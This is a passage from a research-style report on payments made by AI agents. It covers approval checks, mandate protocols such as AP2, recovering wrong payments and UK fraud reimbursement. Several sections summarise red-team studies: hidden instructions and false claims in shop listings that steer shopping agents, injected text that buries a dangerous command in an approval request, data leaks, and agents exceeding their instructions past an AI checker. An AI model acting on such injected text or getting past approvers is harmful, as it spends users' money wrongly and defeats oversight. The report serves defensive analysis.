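- Remaining errors that both miss, as a share of all errors: 0.95 × 0.0526² = 0.26%
- All errors that both miss: 5% + 0.26% = about 5.3%

| Number of checkers | All misses independent | 5% of errors mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A third checker who shares the first two checkers' blind spot adds almost nothing, which is roughly what happened at Citibank. Giving checkers different information helps more than having them take greater care. If the first checker misses 10 per cent of errors, and the second misses 30 per cent but works from separate records that do not share the blind spot, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 per cent. That is fewer than two careful people reading the same screen would miss.

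The nurses' results fit this pattern. A nurse working alone missed 33.7 per cent of errors, so if two nurses missed errors independently, a pair would miss 0.337² = 11.4 per cent. The pairs missed 22.3 per cent, about twice as many. This would happen if a fifth of the errors misled both nurses and each missed about 17 per cent of the rest, though it could also mean that nurses tried less hard in pairs. ISMP similarly distinguishes a mental slip, which a colleague will rarely repeat, from an error with an outside cause, such as a badly designed label, which may mislead a colleague too.

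### People who approve an agent's actions

When an agent enters payments, its owner or an employee becomes the second approver. If the user is present, AP2 requires her to approve the final purchase on a trusted screen. The best recent evidence on how people handle such requests comes from programming, where agents ask permission before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests, and that people who see many requests stop paying close attention. The approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because even a perfect approver would approve 99.8 per cent of payments if 20 in 10,000 were wrong. Measuring attention requires knowing how many of the approved requests the user should have refused.

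The same company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This can work for code, since a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but it works badly for a stablecoin transfer that becomes final in a second.

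*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped double checks when they were busy, when colleagues interrupted them, when no second nurse was available or when the risk seemed low. An owner who gets an approval request during a meeting is in much the same position. After fifty correct payments, the risk will also seem low, even if the next payment is wrong.

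An approver may have little independent information if the agent writes the request. In 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed that text planted in a software bug report could make a coding agent pad its approval request until the dangerous command scrolled out of view. An agent can also mislead its approver by mistake. Lobstar Wilde wrongly believed it was sending a $300 gift, and if it had asked Nik Pash to approve that gift, he would probably have agreed.

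### A second AI model as checker

Firms have an obvious reason to use a second model as the approver, since it can review every request at any hour without the boredom that human reviewers face. Anthropic's auto mode replaces many of its coding agent's permission requests with a check by another Claude model. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision.

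In Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In many of the misses, the checker identified the danger but took something in the user's messages as permission. A payment checker could likewise accept an agent's reading of "sort out the Larch invoice" as consent to pay any amount.

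If those rates held for payments, the checker would stop about 17 of the 20 wrong payments in 10,000 and hold about 40 correct ones, far fewer than the 499 false alarms from the payee name check in the earlier example. But payments differ from code, and nobody has published comparable figures for them.

Two models can also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had four options, so wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*,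 found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them.

Buying the checker from another company may therefore help less than a firm expects. Changing what the checker does is probably more useful. If it reads the invoice and records the amount before seeing the agent's figure, ordinary software can compare the two numbers. This will expose a misreading unless both models make the same one. Also checking the amount against the purchase order would catch some of these shared errors, since a smudged digit on the invoice does not affect the order. A checker that reads only the order and the firm's payment records also avoids any hidden text in the invoice.

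### What the approver should see

Suppose an agent prepares a €40,000 payment to Larch Joinery Ltd for an invoice of €4,000. A request that reads "Approve payment of Larch invoice?" invites a yes. A better request would show the approver:

- the original invoice and purchase order, not the agent's summary of them;
- the total that will leave the account, which the payment software calculates from the final instruction;
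- the payee's name and account number from the firm's own records, with the date anyone last changed them;
- earlier payments to the same supplier, for example six of between €3,100 and €4,600;
- the balance after the payment, and whether the firm could get the money back.

Seeing the total would have exposed the Revlon error. For a large irreversible payment, the software could also prompt the approver to type the invoice total before showing the agent's figure. This takes a few seconds and is hard to do without opening the invoice. Like the checklist instruction for nurses to verify the patient's identifiers, it calls for a specific comparison rather than general care.

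The approver also needs to feel able to refuse a payment. ISMP notes that people sometimes fail to question someone senior, and an employee may be equally reluctant to delay a payment that the chief executive's agent has marked urgent. A firm can reduce this pressure by letting any approver hold a payment, without giving a reason, until somebody has called the payee.

### Measuring approvers with planted errors

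A firm can measure how often its approvers catch errors by planting some. Software would occasionally change the amount or account number in a payment request, record whether the approver noticed, and cancel the altered payment before any money is sent. Staff would know about the tests but not when they happen. The tests might also improve attention, because someone who finds a planted error every week has a reason to keep looking.

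Researchers could compare methods by randomly assigning agents' payment requests to five kinds of check: a person who sees the agent's summary, a person who sees the original documents and types in the amount, a model from the agent's own provider, a model from another provider, and fixed software rules. They could send some requests to two checkers separately and count the errors that both missed. They would need roughly 260 planted errors in each group to distinguish a joint miss rate of 1 per cent from one of 5.3 per cent.

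Planting errors more often would let researchers run a smaller trial but make it less realistic. At 1 error in 500 payments, the rate in ordinary work, they would need 130,000 payments per group. At 1 in 50 they would need only 13,000, but approvers would see errors ten times as often as usual and would probably catch more of them. Researchers could run part of the trial at each rate and continue for several months, since an approver who reads every invoice in the first week may have stopped by the tenth. They should also count the correct payments that each method rejects, because a method can catch more errors simply by rejecting more payments.

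## Do signed instructions protect a user whose agent has been misled?

A user who signs a mandate can approve the wrong payment, just as a manager who sees only an agent's summary can. Her signature shows that she approved the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the record may still describe something she never wanted. Suppose a shop's web page convinces her agent that the $112 running shoe has been discontinued and that a $180 model replaces it. The agent may put the more expensive shoe in the mandate, and if she signs it, every later check will succeed.

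Google designed AP2 on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent agents from being misled. In the AP2 documentation, it claims only that the worst-case harm is "strictly bounded", because other parties check each purchase against the mandate's conditions. Four research teams tested AP2's defences during 2026, and their results suggest that the claim holds only if the conditions are tight and someone other than the agent enforces them.

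### Shop listings that change what the agent buys

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) published what appear to be the first prompt injection tests on AP2. They built a shopping agent on version 0.1, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for basketball shoes to wear outdoors. When one product's description contained a hidden instruction to favour that product, the agent ranked it first in all ten runs. In six runs, the ranking clearly contradicted the request, for example by ignoring a preferred brand. In ten runs without the instruction, the agent ranked products sensibly. The tests show that the agent gave bad advice, but the user still had to approve the basket, so they don't show that anyone would have bought the shoes.

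In a second test, a dishonest user tried to persuade the agent to reveal another customer's stored data and succeeded in two of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 51 per cent. The wallet's access control failed because it relied on the agent to specify whose data to return. A wallet that returns data only for the logged-in account would prevent the leak even if the agent were completely misled.

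*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) reports a larger test, run in September on Google's unmodified sample code for version 0.2. A dishonest shop used its listing text to try to change three things.

| What the text tried to change | Runs | Success rate | Protection that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose payment methods the agent looked up | 50 | 90% | The wallet let the agent name any account |
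| The basket's items, price or payee | 50 | 56% | Nothing compared the basket with the listing |
| The agent's choice between two genuine products | 90 | 73% | The model believed a false claim |

The rates are high partly because the researchers kept rewriting the text until it worked better. Their first wordings succeeded in 32 per cent of runs for the payment lookup and 14 per cent for the basket. The 73 per cent comes from the newer of two Gemini Flash-Lite models, and the same claims misled the older one in 23 per cent of runs. The 56 per cent is the share of runs that produced an altered basket. No human shoppers took part, so it is unknown how many people would have approved one.

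False claims about products are the hardest of the three to stop. Developers train models to ignore commands hidden in web pages, but "this shoe is discontinued" is not a command, and a useful agent has to act on such statements when they are true. All 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tested were vulnerable, at rates from 23 to 73 per cent, and the more expensive ones were not reliably safer. The claims misled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 41 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in about 1 per cent. Claude often offered to check availability with the shop, so a model can learn to treat such a claim as something to verify. All three companies have since released newer models, so the rates may have changed.

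The same team tested one false claim on Google's consumer assistant. The assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all twelve trials when it read the claim on a web page, where a shopping agent would find it. Google has accepted the payment-lookup problem as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it.

### Using one approval twice

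A valid mandate can also go wrong after the user signs it. Agents retry requests when a connection drops, run tasks in parallel and leave copies of their messages in log files, so a mandate can reach a shop twice, or reach the wrong shop, through an accident or an attack. Four eBay researchers studied this in February, before version 0.2 came out (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026, *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*).

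One proposal places a verifier between agents and shops to make two checks at the time of payment. In the first, the verifier computes a hash of the task, agent, shop and permitted action, and compares it with the hash in the mandate. In the second, it looks up the mandate's one-time number in a shared register and marks it as used in the same step, so two copies arriving together cannot both pass.

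In a simulation, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of the attacks. The proposed verifier stopped all of them without rejecting any valid requests. Each of its two checks caught attacks that the other missed. The proposed verifier took about 3.8 milliseconds per payment at 10,000 payments a second.

Lan and colleagues built the weaker verifier from their own reading of the specification, and it lacked exactly the checks needed to stop these attacks, so the contrast between 0 and 100 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The speed result is more useful, because if a register of used mandates adds four thousandths of a second to a payment, a payment firm can hardly reject one as too slow.

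Version 0.2, released in April, fixed much of what they found. Each closed mandate must now contain a hash of the open mandate behind it, and each open mandate must name the agent's key. The shop must also confirm that the mandate matches its latest checkout. A thief who copies a mandate from a log file should no longer be able to use it at another shop or for another basket.

An agent can still sign several new closed mandates under one open mandate, as the agent in the earlier example did when it bought shoes from both Alder and Birch. A register of one-time numbers would not catch this, because each closed mandate has a new number.

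### Who can enforce single use

AP2 forbids the shopping agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the last attempt. But Google treats the agent as a potential attacker, and the security section makes the agent's "non-deterministic portion", the language model, responsible for following this rule. That may be a drafting mistake, since Google also suggests controlling the agent's key with ordinary code. Such code would be much harder to mislead, but it belongs to the company that runs the agent, and nobody else can see whether it works.

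Other parties could count purchases, but each sees only some of them:

- Alder can refuse a second order under a mandate it has already accepted. It cannot see an order at Birch.
- A payment processor sees the payments of the shops it serves, which may include only one of the two.
- The credential provider sees every request to use the cards it holds, and sees it before any money moves.
- A card network sees its own cards across different wallets, but not another network's cards or a stablecoin payment.

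The credential provider is in the best position to detect a repeated mandate. It can still miss a purchase if the mandate allows cards from two wallets, because the agent could use a card from a different wallet at each shop. The mandate should therefore name a single card. The provider should also recognise a repeated mandate by the part the user signed. The hash in the closed mandate is less reliable because it changes with the conditions the agent chooses to reveal.

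AP2 makes this counting optional for a single-use mandate. Oddly, it is stricter about mandates intended for repeated use. If a user authorises twelve monthly purchases, for example, whoever checks the mandate must track earlier payments against any total budget or maximum number of purchases it includes.

A wallet could use the stricter rule to close the gap by adding two conditions to the shoe mandate, a maximum of one purchase and a total budget of $119.99. After a $112 purchase from Alder, a $115 purchase from Birch would bring the total to $227, so the credential provider would have to refuse it. A provider that did not support these conditions would have to reject the mandate, which is inconvenient but safe.

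This works only if providers keep the totals. One small vendor of checking software records both conditions but does not yet enforce them from one payment to the next, according to Farigate's *What your agent platform must present*.

### Faults in the protocol and faults in the software around it

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest study of version 0.2. It lists 48 threats and scores each by averaging a standard measure of software vulnerability with a measure of how much features such as autonomy and tool use make it worse. Assuming no safeguards are in place, it rates eight threats as high risk. Eight independent raters, who between them scored 25 of the threats, agreed with the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings, so the scores are fairly consistent, but they do not measure how often anyone would attempt these attacks. Reusing a mandate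 scored 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 for a group of agents, just below the high-risk threshold of 7.0.

No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the team built a testbed and demonstrated five attacks that together cover the eight high-risk threats.

In the first, a user wants a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need up to $80 of headroom. A second AI model is supposed to compare the mandate with the user's request, but someone has loosened its instructions and it accepts the explanation. The approval screen presents the $80 as headroom, the user approves it, and the merchant charges $80 for the same camera. Every signature is valid, but a fixed rule comparing the mandate's maximum with the user's $50 limit would have stopped the purchase.

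| What the attacker achieved | Protection that failed | Source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| An $80 mandate from a $50 request | A language model decided whether to question the increase | The test system; AP2 does not cover how an agent drafts a mandate |
| Use of tools reserved for the credential provider | The provider trusted the connection without checking who was calling | The test system; AP2 leaves access to tools to developers |
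| A payment token belonging to a rival shop's customer | A shared database did not record which shop each token was for | The test system |
| A purchase under version 0.1 instead of 0.2 | The agent accepted an address that only resembled the official one | The test system |
| A stolen card used without an extra identity check | Payment firms believed risk information written by the agent | Google's sample code |

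A careful developer could avoid all five mistakes, and Aviv and colleagues give a remedy for each. The demonstrations show what can go wrong in the parts of a system that AP2 leaves to developers, but they do not show that any company has made these mistakes. The stolen-card case is more worrying than the others because developers often copy sample code, and in the sample the shopping agent fills in the risk information that the specification says the trusted surface collects. Switching to version 0.1 would remove the new protections against reuse.

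AP2 has three weaknesses that would remain even if every developer followed the specification perfectly. Only the agent is required to count purchases under a single-use mandate. The wallet lookup happens before any mandate exists, so no mandate can restrict it. And the only check that the mandate matches the user's original words is her own reading of the approval screen.

### Other protocols leave the agent's judgement out too

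AP2's rivals have the same limitation. Mao and colleagues compared eight protocols and tool interfaces on five aspects of security and found that none covered all five. They classed the soundness of the agent's decisions as outside the scope of AP2, x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe developed with the blockchain company Tempo.

The protocols tie a payment approval to different things. AP2 ties it to conditions and a basket, and x402 ties it to a single request. The Machine Payments Protocol can tie it to the exact contents of the request, so nobody can attach an approved payment to an altered request. However, a misled agent could still write the wrong request and make a valid payment for it.

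Another approach is escrow. The Agent Commerce Protocol from Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform for AI agents, holds the buyer's money until a third agent judges whether the seller delivered what was agreed. (It is unrelated to the similarly named protocol from OpenAI and Stripe.) Escrow gives the buyer some time to notice a problem before the payment becomes final. But the third agent compares the delivery with terms that the buyer's agent may have been misled into accepting, and Mao and colleagues warn that a seller could bribe or secretly control the third agent.

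### A broad mandate and a narrow one

AP2's defenders can accept all of these findings and still argue that mandates help, because they limit what a misled agent can buy and leave evidence of what happened. How much a mandate limits the agent depends on its terms. Suppose a user who wants the $112 shoe signs one of two open mandates. The broad one allows any item from any shop, up to $300. The narrow one allows one pair of that shoe from Alder or Birch, up to $119.99. Suppose also that Birch, which charges $115, is dishonest.

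| What the misled agent tries to buy | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| The shoe, from an attacker's fake shop | Allowed | The credential provider refuses |
| A $180 shoe from Birch | Allowed | The credential provider refuses |
| A different $115 shoe from Birch | Allowed | Only Birch can refuse |
| The right shoe and $4 socks from Birch | Allowed | Only Birch can refuse |
| A second pair of the right shoe | Allowed unless a firm keeps count | Allowed unless a firm keeps count |

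Data from Louck and colleagues support most of this. They collected manipulated purchases from tests of 27 models and ran them through AP2's own checks. A list of allowed payees stopped all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A limit equal to the expected price stopped all 534 inflated prices and all 567 switches to a more expensive product, though a generous limit would have let the more expensive products through. Neither check stopped any of the 597 baskets with an unrequested extra item, because the total had not changed. The team applied the checks to recorded purchases, so the results do not show how an agent would behave after a refusal.

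The payment firms see only a hash of the basket, so they cannot notice the socks, and when the shop is the attacker, nobody independent checks the items. Louck and colleagues propose that software on the agent's side record each listing when the agent first sees it and reject a basket that differs. This check would catch the socks, but not the different $115 shoe if Birch had listed it honestly at that price.

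Louck and colleagues also criticise Google's sample mandates for purchases made with the user present, because they contain no conditions. The criticism is only partly fair, because in that mode the user approves the final basket herself. Her approval replaces the conditions, and how well it protects her depends on how carefully she reads the screen. If she were away, a mandate without conditions would leave a misled agent almost unrestricted.

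Defenders of narrow mandates tend to overlook that the agent must read shop listings before it can put an exact item number in the mandate, and a dishonest shop can use those listings to mislead it. The user should therefore type the price limit herself and pick the product from a list on the trusted surface. She cannot narrow some requests, such as "find me a good hotel", without doing most of the agent's work herself.

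For requests like these, Louck and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm whenever the agent passes over a cheaper product that also fits. In one test, their rule flagged all 68 successful manipulations. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product with no stated budget, but none of the 8 with one. Stating a budget turns off the confirmation, however, so a user who allows $300 would not be asked when her agent switched from the $112 shoe to the $180 one.

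The second argument, about evidence, is strongest when the records contradict each other. If Birch adds socks, the user's mandate lists one item and Birch's signed checkout lists two, which is good proof against Birch. The argument is weak when the agent chose badly. In the 68 manipulated purchases, each basket contained a genuine product at its advertised price, and the researchers found nothing wrong when they checked the signed records. The false claim was in the listing, which is not part of the mandate. The agent's provider could save the pages the agent reads, and without them the user might be unable to prove that anyone deceived the agent. In the camera case, the evidence would weaken the user's claim because it shows that she approved $80.

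### What real purchases could show

None of the four studies tested real shoppers with an approval screen, so nobody knows how often people catch a wrong product before they sign. To find out, researchers could recruit volunteers, give their agents real shopping tasks and include some test shops with misleading listings. If nine in ten people noticed the $180 shoe, a model that is misled by 73 per cent of false claims would lead to a wrong purchase about 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 66 per cent if only one in ten noticed.

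Companies that run agents could test the mandates by randomly assigning new users different default settings. One group would get only a price limit, and the other would also get a list of allowed shops, a single card and a maximum of one purchase. The companies would compare how much money each group spent on purchases that users later rejected. They would also need to count the purchases users wanted but the stricter settings blocked, because users who meet too many refusals will probably loosen the settings.

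Credential providers could use their own records to publish how often two purchases arrive under one single-use mandate. If a provider checked 30,000 such mandates and found no repeats, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 10,000. Providers should keep counting even then, because an attacker who found a way to make agents buy twice could quickly raise the rate.

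## Can wrong payments be recovered, and does making banks repay reduce losses?

When a wrong payment has passed every check, someone can retrieve the money from the recipient, or a firm can repay the payer from its own funds. Retrieval works only until the money is out of reach, which can happen quickly. For example, the stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens sold them within about fifteen minutes.

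### Asking a British bank to recover a mistaken transfer

If an agent sends £600 of rent to a stranger because it copied the account number wrongly, the user's bank can use Credit Payment Recovery, a procedure British banks have agreed among themselves. Nationwide's *I've paid the wrong account* explains that the bank contacts the recipient's bank within two working days, and the recipient's bank then has 18 working days to respond. The recipient has 15 working days to dispute the claim, according to Griffin's *Credit payment recovery*. The user should therefore have an answer within 20 working days.

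If the mistake is clear, the recipient's bank can set aside whatever is left of the £600 and return it unless the recipient objects. Finextra's *UK consumers to get redress for mobile and online payments sent in error* explains that in less clear cases, the bank takes no money without the recipient's consent. If the recipient refuses, the user may have to go to court. Her bank must give her any information it has that she needs to bring a claim.

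AIB NI's *What can I do if a Regular payment/Standing Order has been sent* warns that recovery is not guaranteed, and British banks do not appear to publish how often it succeeds. An agent's records could improve the chance of recovery, because a stored supplier account number that differs by one digit from the number paid is good evidence of a mistake.

The procedure is for mistakes. Monzo's *A bank transfer I sent hasn't arrived* tells customers that the bank handles scams through a different process.

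### How Brazil follows stolen money

Brazil's Pix system has a return mechanism for fraud and for faults in the banks' own systems. It does not cover a customer who picks the wrong recipient, who has to ask that person to send the money back. A fraud victim has 80 days to make a claim, which then runs as follows:

1. The victim disputes the payment in her bank's app, and her bank notifies the recipient's bank.
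2. The recipient's bank freezes what remains in the account.
3. The banks have up to seven days to decide whether the payment was fraudulent.
4. If it was, the recipient's bank returns the frozen money within 96 hours.

The first version, launched in November 2021, could recover money only from the account that the victim had paid. Criminals usually emptied that account quickly. According to Brazilian press reports based on central bank data, less than a tenth of the disputed money was returned.

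The latest version, which became available in November 2025 and compulsory in February 2026, follows the money into later accounts. If a victim sends R$5,000 to one account and its owner immediately sends R$3,000 to a second and R$2,000 to a third, the old version would find nothing, while the new one can freeze money in both later accounts. It still cannot recover withdrawn cash.

### Freezing stablecoins

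Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can stop an address from sending or receiving it. Tether, which issues USDT, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else. In 2020, Tether recovered about $1 million that a trader had sent to the wrong address, so an issuer can correct an honest mistake if it chooses to.

But a payer has no general right to this help. A thief can also exchange stablecoins for a cryptocurrency with no issuer before a court order or police request arrives. Issuers announce how much they have frozen, but those figures don't measure how much payers got back.

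| Scheme | Payer's honest mistake | Fraud | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Credit Payment Recovery | Yes | Separate process | Answer within 20 working days |
| Pix return mechanism | No | Yes | Claim within 80 days |
| Stablecoin freeze | At the issuer's discretion | Usually through police or a court | None fixed |
| UK reimbursement rule | No | Yes | Claim within 13 months |

### Repaying victims when the money has gone

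The UK reimbursement rule makes payment firms repay victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud even if nobody recovers the money. It took effect on 7 October 2024 for Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, and CHAPS, which carries high-value payments. It protects individuals, very small businesses and charities.

The payer's firm must normally repay within five business days, up to £85,000, and the firm that received the money bears half the cost. If a victim loses £120,000, each firm must pay £42,500, and she may have to bear the remaining £35,000. The payer's firm may also deduct up to £100, or refuse the claim if she was not careful enough, for example by ignoring its warnings. It cannot do either if she was vulnerable in a way that made it harder to protect herself.

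The rule does not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes about goods. RUSI noted that it also may not cover fraud that deceives only an agent.

Before the new rule, many large banks already repaid victims under a voluntary code. In 2023 its members repaid 68 per cent of their customers' losses, while other firms repaid 17 per cent. But the firm that received the money generally paid nothing. The new rule made receiving firms pay too, which gave every firm a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.

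### What changed in the first year

The best evidence on whether the rule worked is Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator. Frontier collected data from 23 payment firms that handle 95 per cent of Faster Payments. It compared the rule's first year with April to December 2023, leaving out the months between because firms already knew the rule was coming. After adjusting for a summer peak, Frontier found that the value of scams fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. The share that firms repaid rose from 54 to 65 per cent.

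Together, these changes helped victims without increasing the total that firms repaid. For every £100 people lost to scams before the rule, they lost about £79 afterwards. Firms repaid £54 of the £100 and about £51 of the £79, so the amount victims were left to cover fell from £46 to £28.

Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud and handling claims. Whether the rule was worth this cost depends on two effects that Frontier Economics could not measure well.

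| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | +73 |
| Firms' extra costs | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Similar fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | +18 |
| Growth in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both effects** | **−4 to 8** |

Criminals may have moved to payments that the rule does not cover, such as international ones. Losses from international scams were stable for several years, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses from scams through cryptocurrency exchanges also grew, from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the rule was final.

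### How much of the fall the rule caused

Every firm came under the rule on the same day, so the evaluation has no control group. Other measures also changed at about the same time. Frontier Economics notes that the payee name check expanded in October 2023 and October 2024, and that about three weeks after the rule took effect, banks gained the power to hold suspicious payments for longer.

There is some reason to credit the rule, because the firms with the most to lose from it improved most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 per cent. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 per cent, and some did not cut it at all. One firm told the evaluators that its new liability had prompted a review led by its chief executive, followed by new detection models and holds on risky payments.

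However, firms with unusually high rates often improve anyway, because some were having a bad year and others had neglected easy fixes. The drops at the worst firms are probably too large to be chance alone, but the evaluation cannot separate the effect of liability from the effect of firms catching up. It supports the claim that the rule contributed to the fall, but does not show that the rule caused the full 21 per cent.

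The Payment Systems Regulator went further when it announced the results, attributing the fall to the policy. Its managing director said the evidence was clear that reimbursement was working.

### Why the banking industry reports a rise

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, seems to contradict the evaluation. It puts APP fraud losses at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19 per cent from 2024.

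Part of the difference arises because UK Finance includes international transfers, same-bank transfers and losses at businesses of every size. The consumer group Which? says losses rose sharply on same-bank and international transfers, which the reimbursement rule does not cover.

Frontier Economics also dates a scam from when the victim pays, while UK Finance dates it from when the bank closes the claim. If someone pays into a fake investment fund in March 2024, realises in August 2025 and has her claim closed that September, Frontier would place her loss before the rule and UK Finance would place it in 2025. Such delays are common, because investment scams may take as long as 18 months on average to come to light.

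Investment scams account for about two thirds of the increase UK Finance reports (£63 million of £92 million). Without them, its total was almost flat, at £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025. Growth in international scams could be offsetting a fall in domestic ones. Frontier also found that the two sets of data broadly agreed once it dated scams by the date of the claim and excluded investment scams. Still, UK Finance says late reporting alone does not explain the rapid rise in investment and similar scams.

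Some of the improvement may not have lasted. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP fraud losses rose 22 per cent to £316 million in the first half of 2026, and cases rose 25 per cent. About 69 per cent of those cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice within days or weeks, so scams from earlier periods cannot explain most of the extra cases. Firms repaid £72.6 million for claims under the rule in the first quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Some of that was for slow claims that could not have appeared in the rule's early months.

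The type of fraud has changed too. Scams that redirect a payment meant for a genuine payee, such as false invoices, have fallen from over half of total losses in 2020 to under a quarter. Losses to scams in which the victim pays the intended recipient, such as purchases from dishonest sellers and fake investments, rose by 35 per cent in 2025. A shopping agent that buys from a fake shop would make the second kind of payment, which banks find harder to spot.

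### Which firms could stop an agent's payment

The British rule made firms that could help prevent the losses pay for them. Banks improved their monitoring, and some set up teams to phone customers and talk them out of a payment. Receiving banks looked for accounts that criminals were using to collect money. Making other firms liable for agents' payments would reduce losses only if those firms could take similar steps.

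| Firm | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | The user's instruction and often the pages the agent read | A payment its own software is about to request |
| Payer's bank | The payee, the amount and the customer's past payments | The payment, before it leaves |
| Recipient's bank | The account holder and other incoming payments | The money, before it moves on |
| Wallet company that controls signing | The budget and destination address | The signature |
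| Merchant | The order and delivery address | The order or shipment |

An AI provider is well placed to stop its own agent's errors but less able to spot a criminal's account, because it does not know who else has paid into that account. A bank has that information but usually does not know what the user told the agent to do. Splitting the cost of fraud between the provider and the bank, as the British rule does between two banks, would give both a reason to share what they know.

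An honest merchant can cancel a duplicate order or give a refund, but if the merchant is dishonest, liability would have to fall on the payment company that lets it accept cards. If someone runs a freely downloadable model on her own computer and pays from a wallet whose key only she holds, there may be no firm on her side to make liable. If she pays in a stablecoin, there may be no firm on the recipient's side either.

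Phoning the customer might work better for agents' payments than for ordinary scams. A fraud victim often believes the criminal and insists on paying. A user whose agent was misled has usually never heard the criminal's story, so she has no reason to defend the payment when the bank asks whether she meant to send £900 to a new account.

The British results do not show whether liability would reduce honest errors, because the rule excludes them. Liability could reduce errors more than it reduces fraud, since a provider can fix a software fault permanently, while fraudsters look for a new method. It could also be expensive for smaller companies. At one payment firm, the change in annual repayments equalled 2.6 per cent of revenue. A new company selling agents might respond to liability by blocking every unfamiliar payee.

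If banks had to repay agents' card and bank payments but nobody had to repay stablecoin transfers, fraud could also move to stablecoins, because criminals would have a reason to ask agents for them.

### Does repayment make people careless?

The evaluation found little sign that the British rule had made people careless. Firms rejected about 3 per cent of claims by value because the customer had not taken enough care, and 0.5 per cent because the customer had invented the fraud. These rates may understate carelessness and false claims, since firms told the evaluators that carelessness was hard to prove, and some suspected that more claims were false than they could reject.

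A more serious difficulty is that most people had not heard of the rule, so it can hardly have made them careless. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), carried out that August, only about a quarter of adults had heard of it, and most of those were unsure. Only 27 per cent were confident that they would get their money back after paying a fraudster.

A better test is to compare victims who got money back with those who didn't. Among those who got money back, 62 per cent said the fraud had made them hesitant about buying from unfamiliar places, compared with 76 per cent of those who got nothing. Repayment may therefore have reduced caution a little, though the two groups could have differed in other ways, such as how much they lost.

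Agent users might react more strongly, because a company that offered refunds would probably advertise them. Users might raise a spending limit from $200 to $2,000. A small deduction from each refund would leave some of the cost with the user, but Britain's £100 deduction would eliminate refunds for most things agents now buy. A deduction of, say, 10 per cent would work for both a $30 order and a $3,000 one. If a user raised an agreed limit, providers could also refuse refunds above the original limit.

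### Measuring the effect of liability

Frontier's comparison will become more reliable as late claims arrive. By the end of 2027, victims will have had more than two years to report investment scams from the rule's first year, so a repeat of the analysis could include most of them.

British data could also provide a rough control group. The rule covers businesses with fewer than ten employees, subject to a financial limit, so researchers could compare how losses changed after October 2024 at businesses with eight or nine employees and at those with ten or eleven. If losses fell more at the smaller businesses, that would be good evidence that the rule worked. Similar falls in both groups would be harder to interpret, because banks may have applied their new controls to all customers.

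An AI agent provider could test whether refunds make users careless by offering a refund guarantee to a randomly chosen half of its new users and giving everyone the same software. It would compare the spending limits that users in each group chose, how long they looked at approval requests and how often payments went wrong. Auditors should check a random sample of payments in both groups, because users with a guarantee have more reason to report an error. The experiment would not test whether liability makes providers more careful.

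To test whether making providers repay reduces losses, researchers need some providers to become liable before others, for example under a law that applies to the largest companies first. Each provider would have to report how many of every 10,000 payments were wrong, what caused each error, how much money it recovered and who bore the remaining loss. It should record each error under the date of the payment and keep updating the figures for at least 18 months, so that late complaints are not mistaken for new errors.
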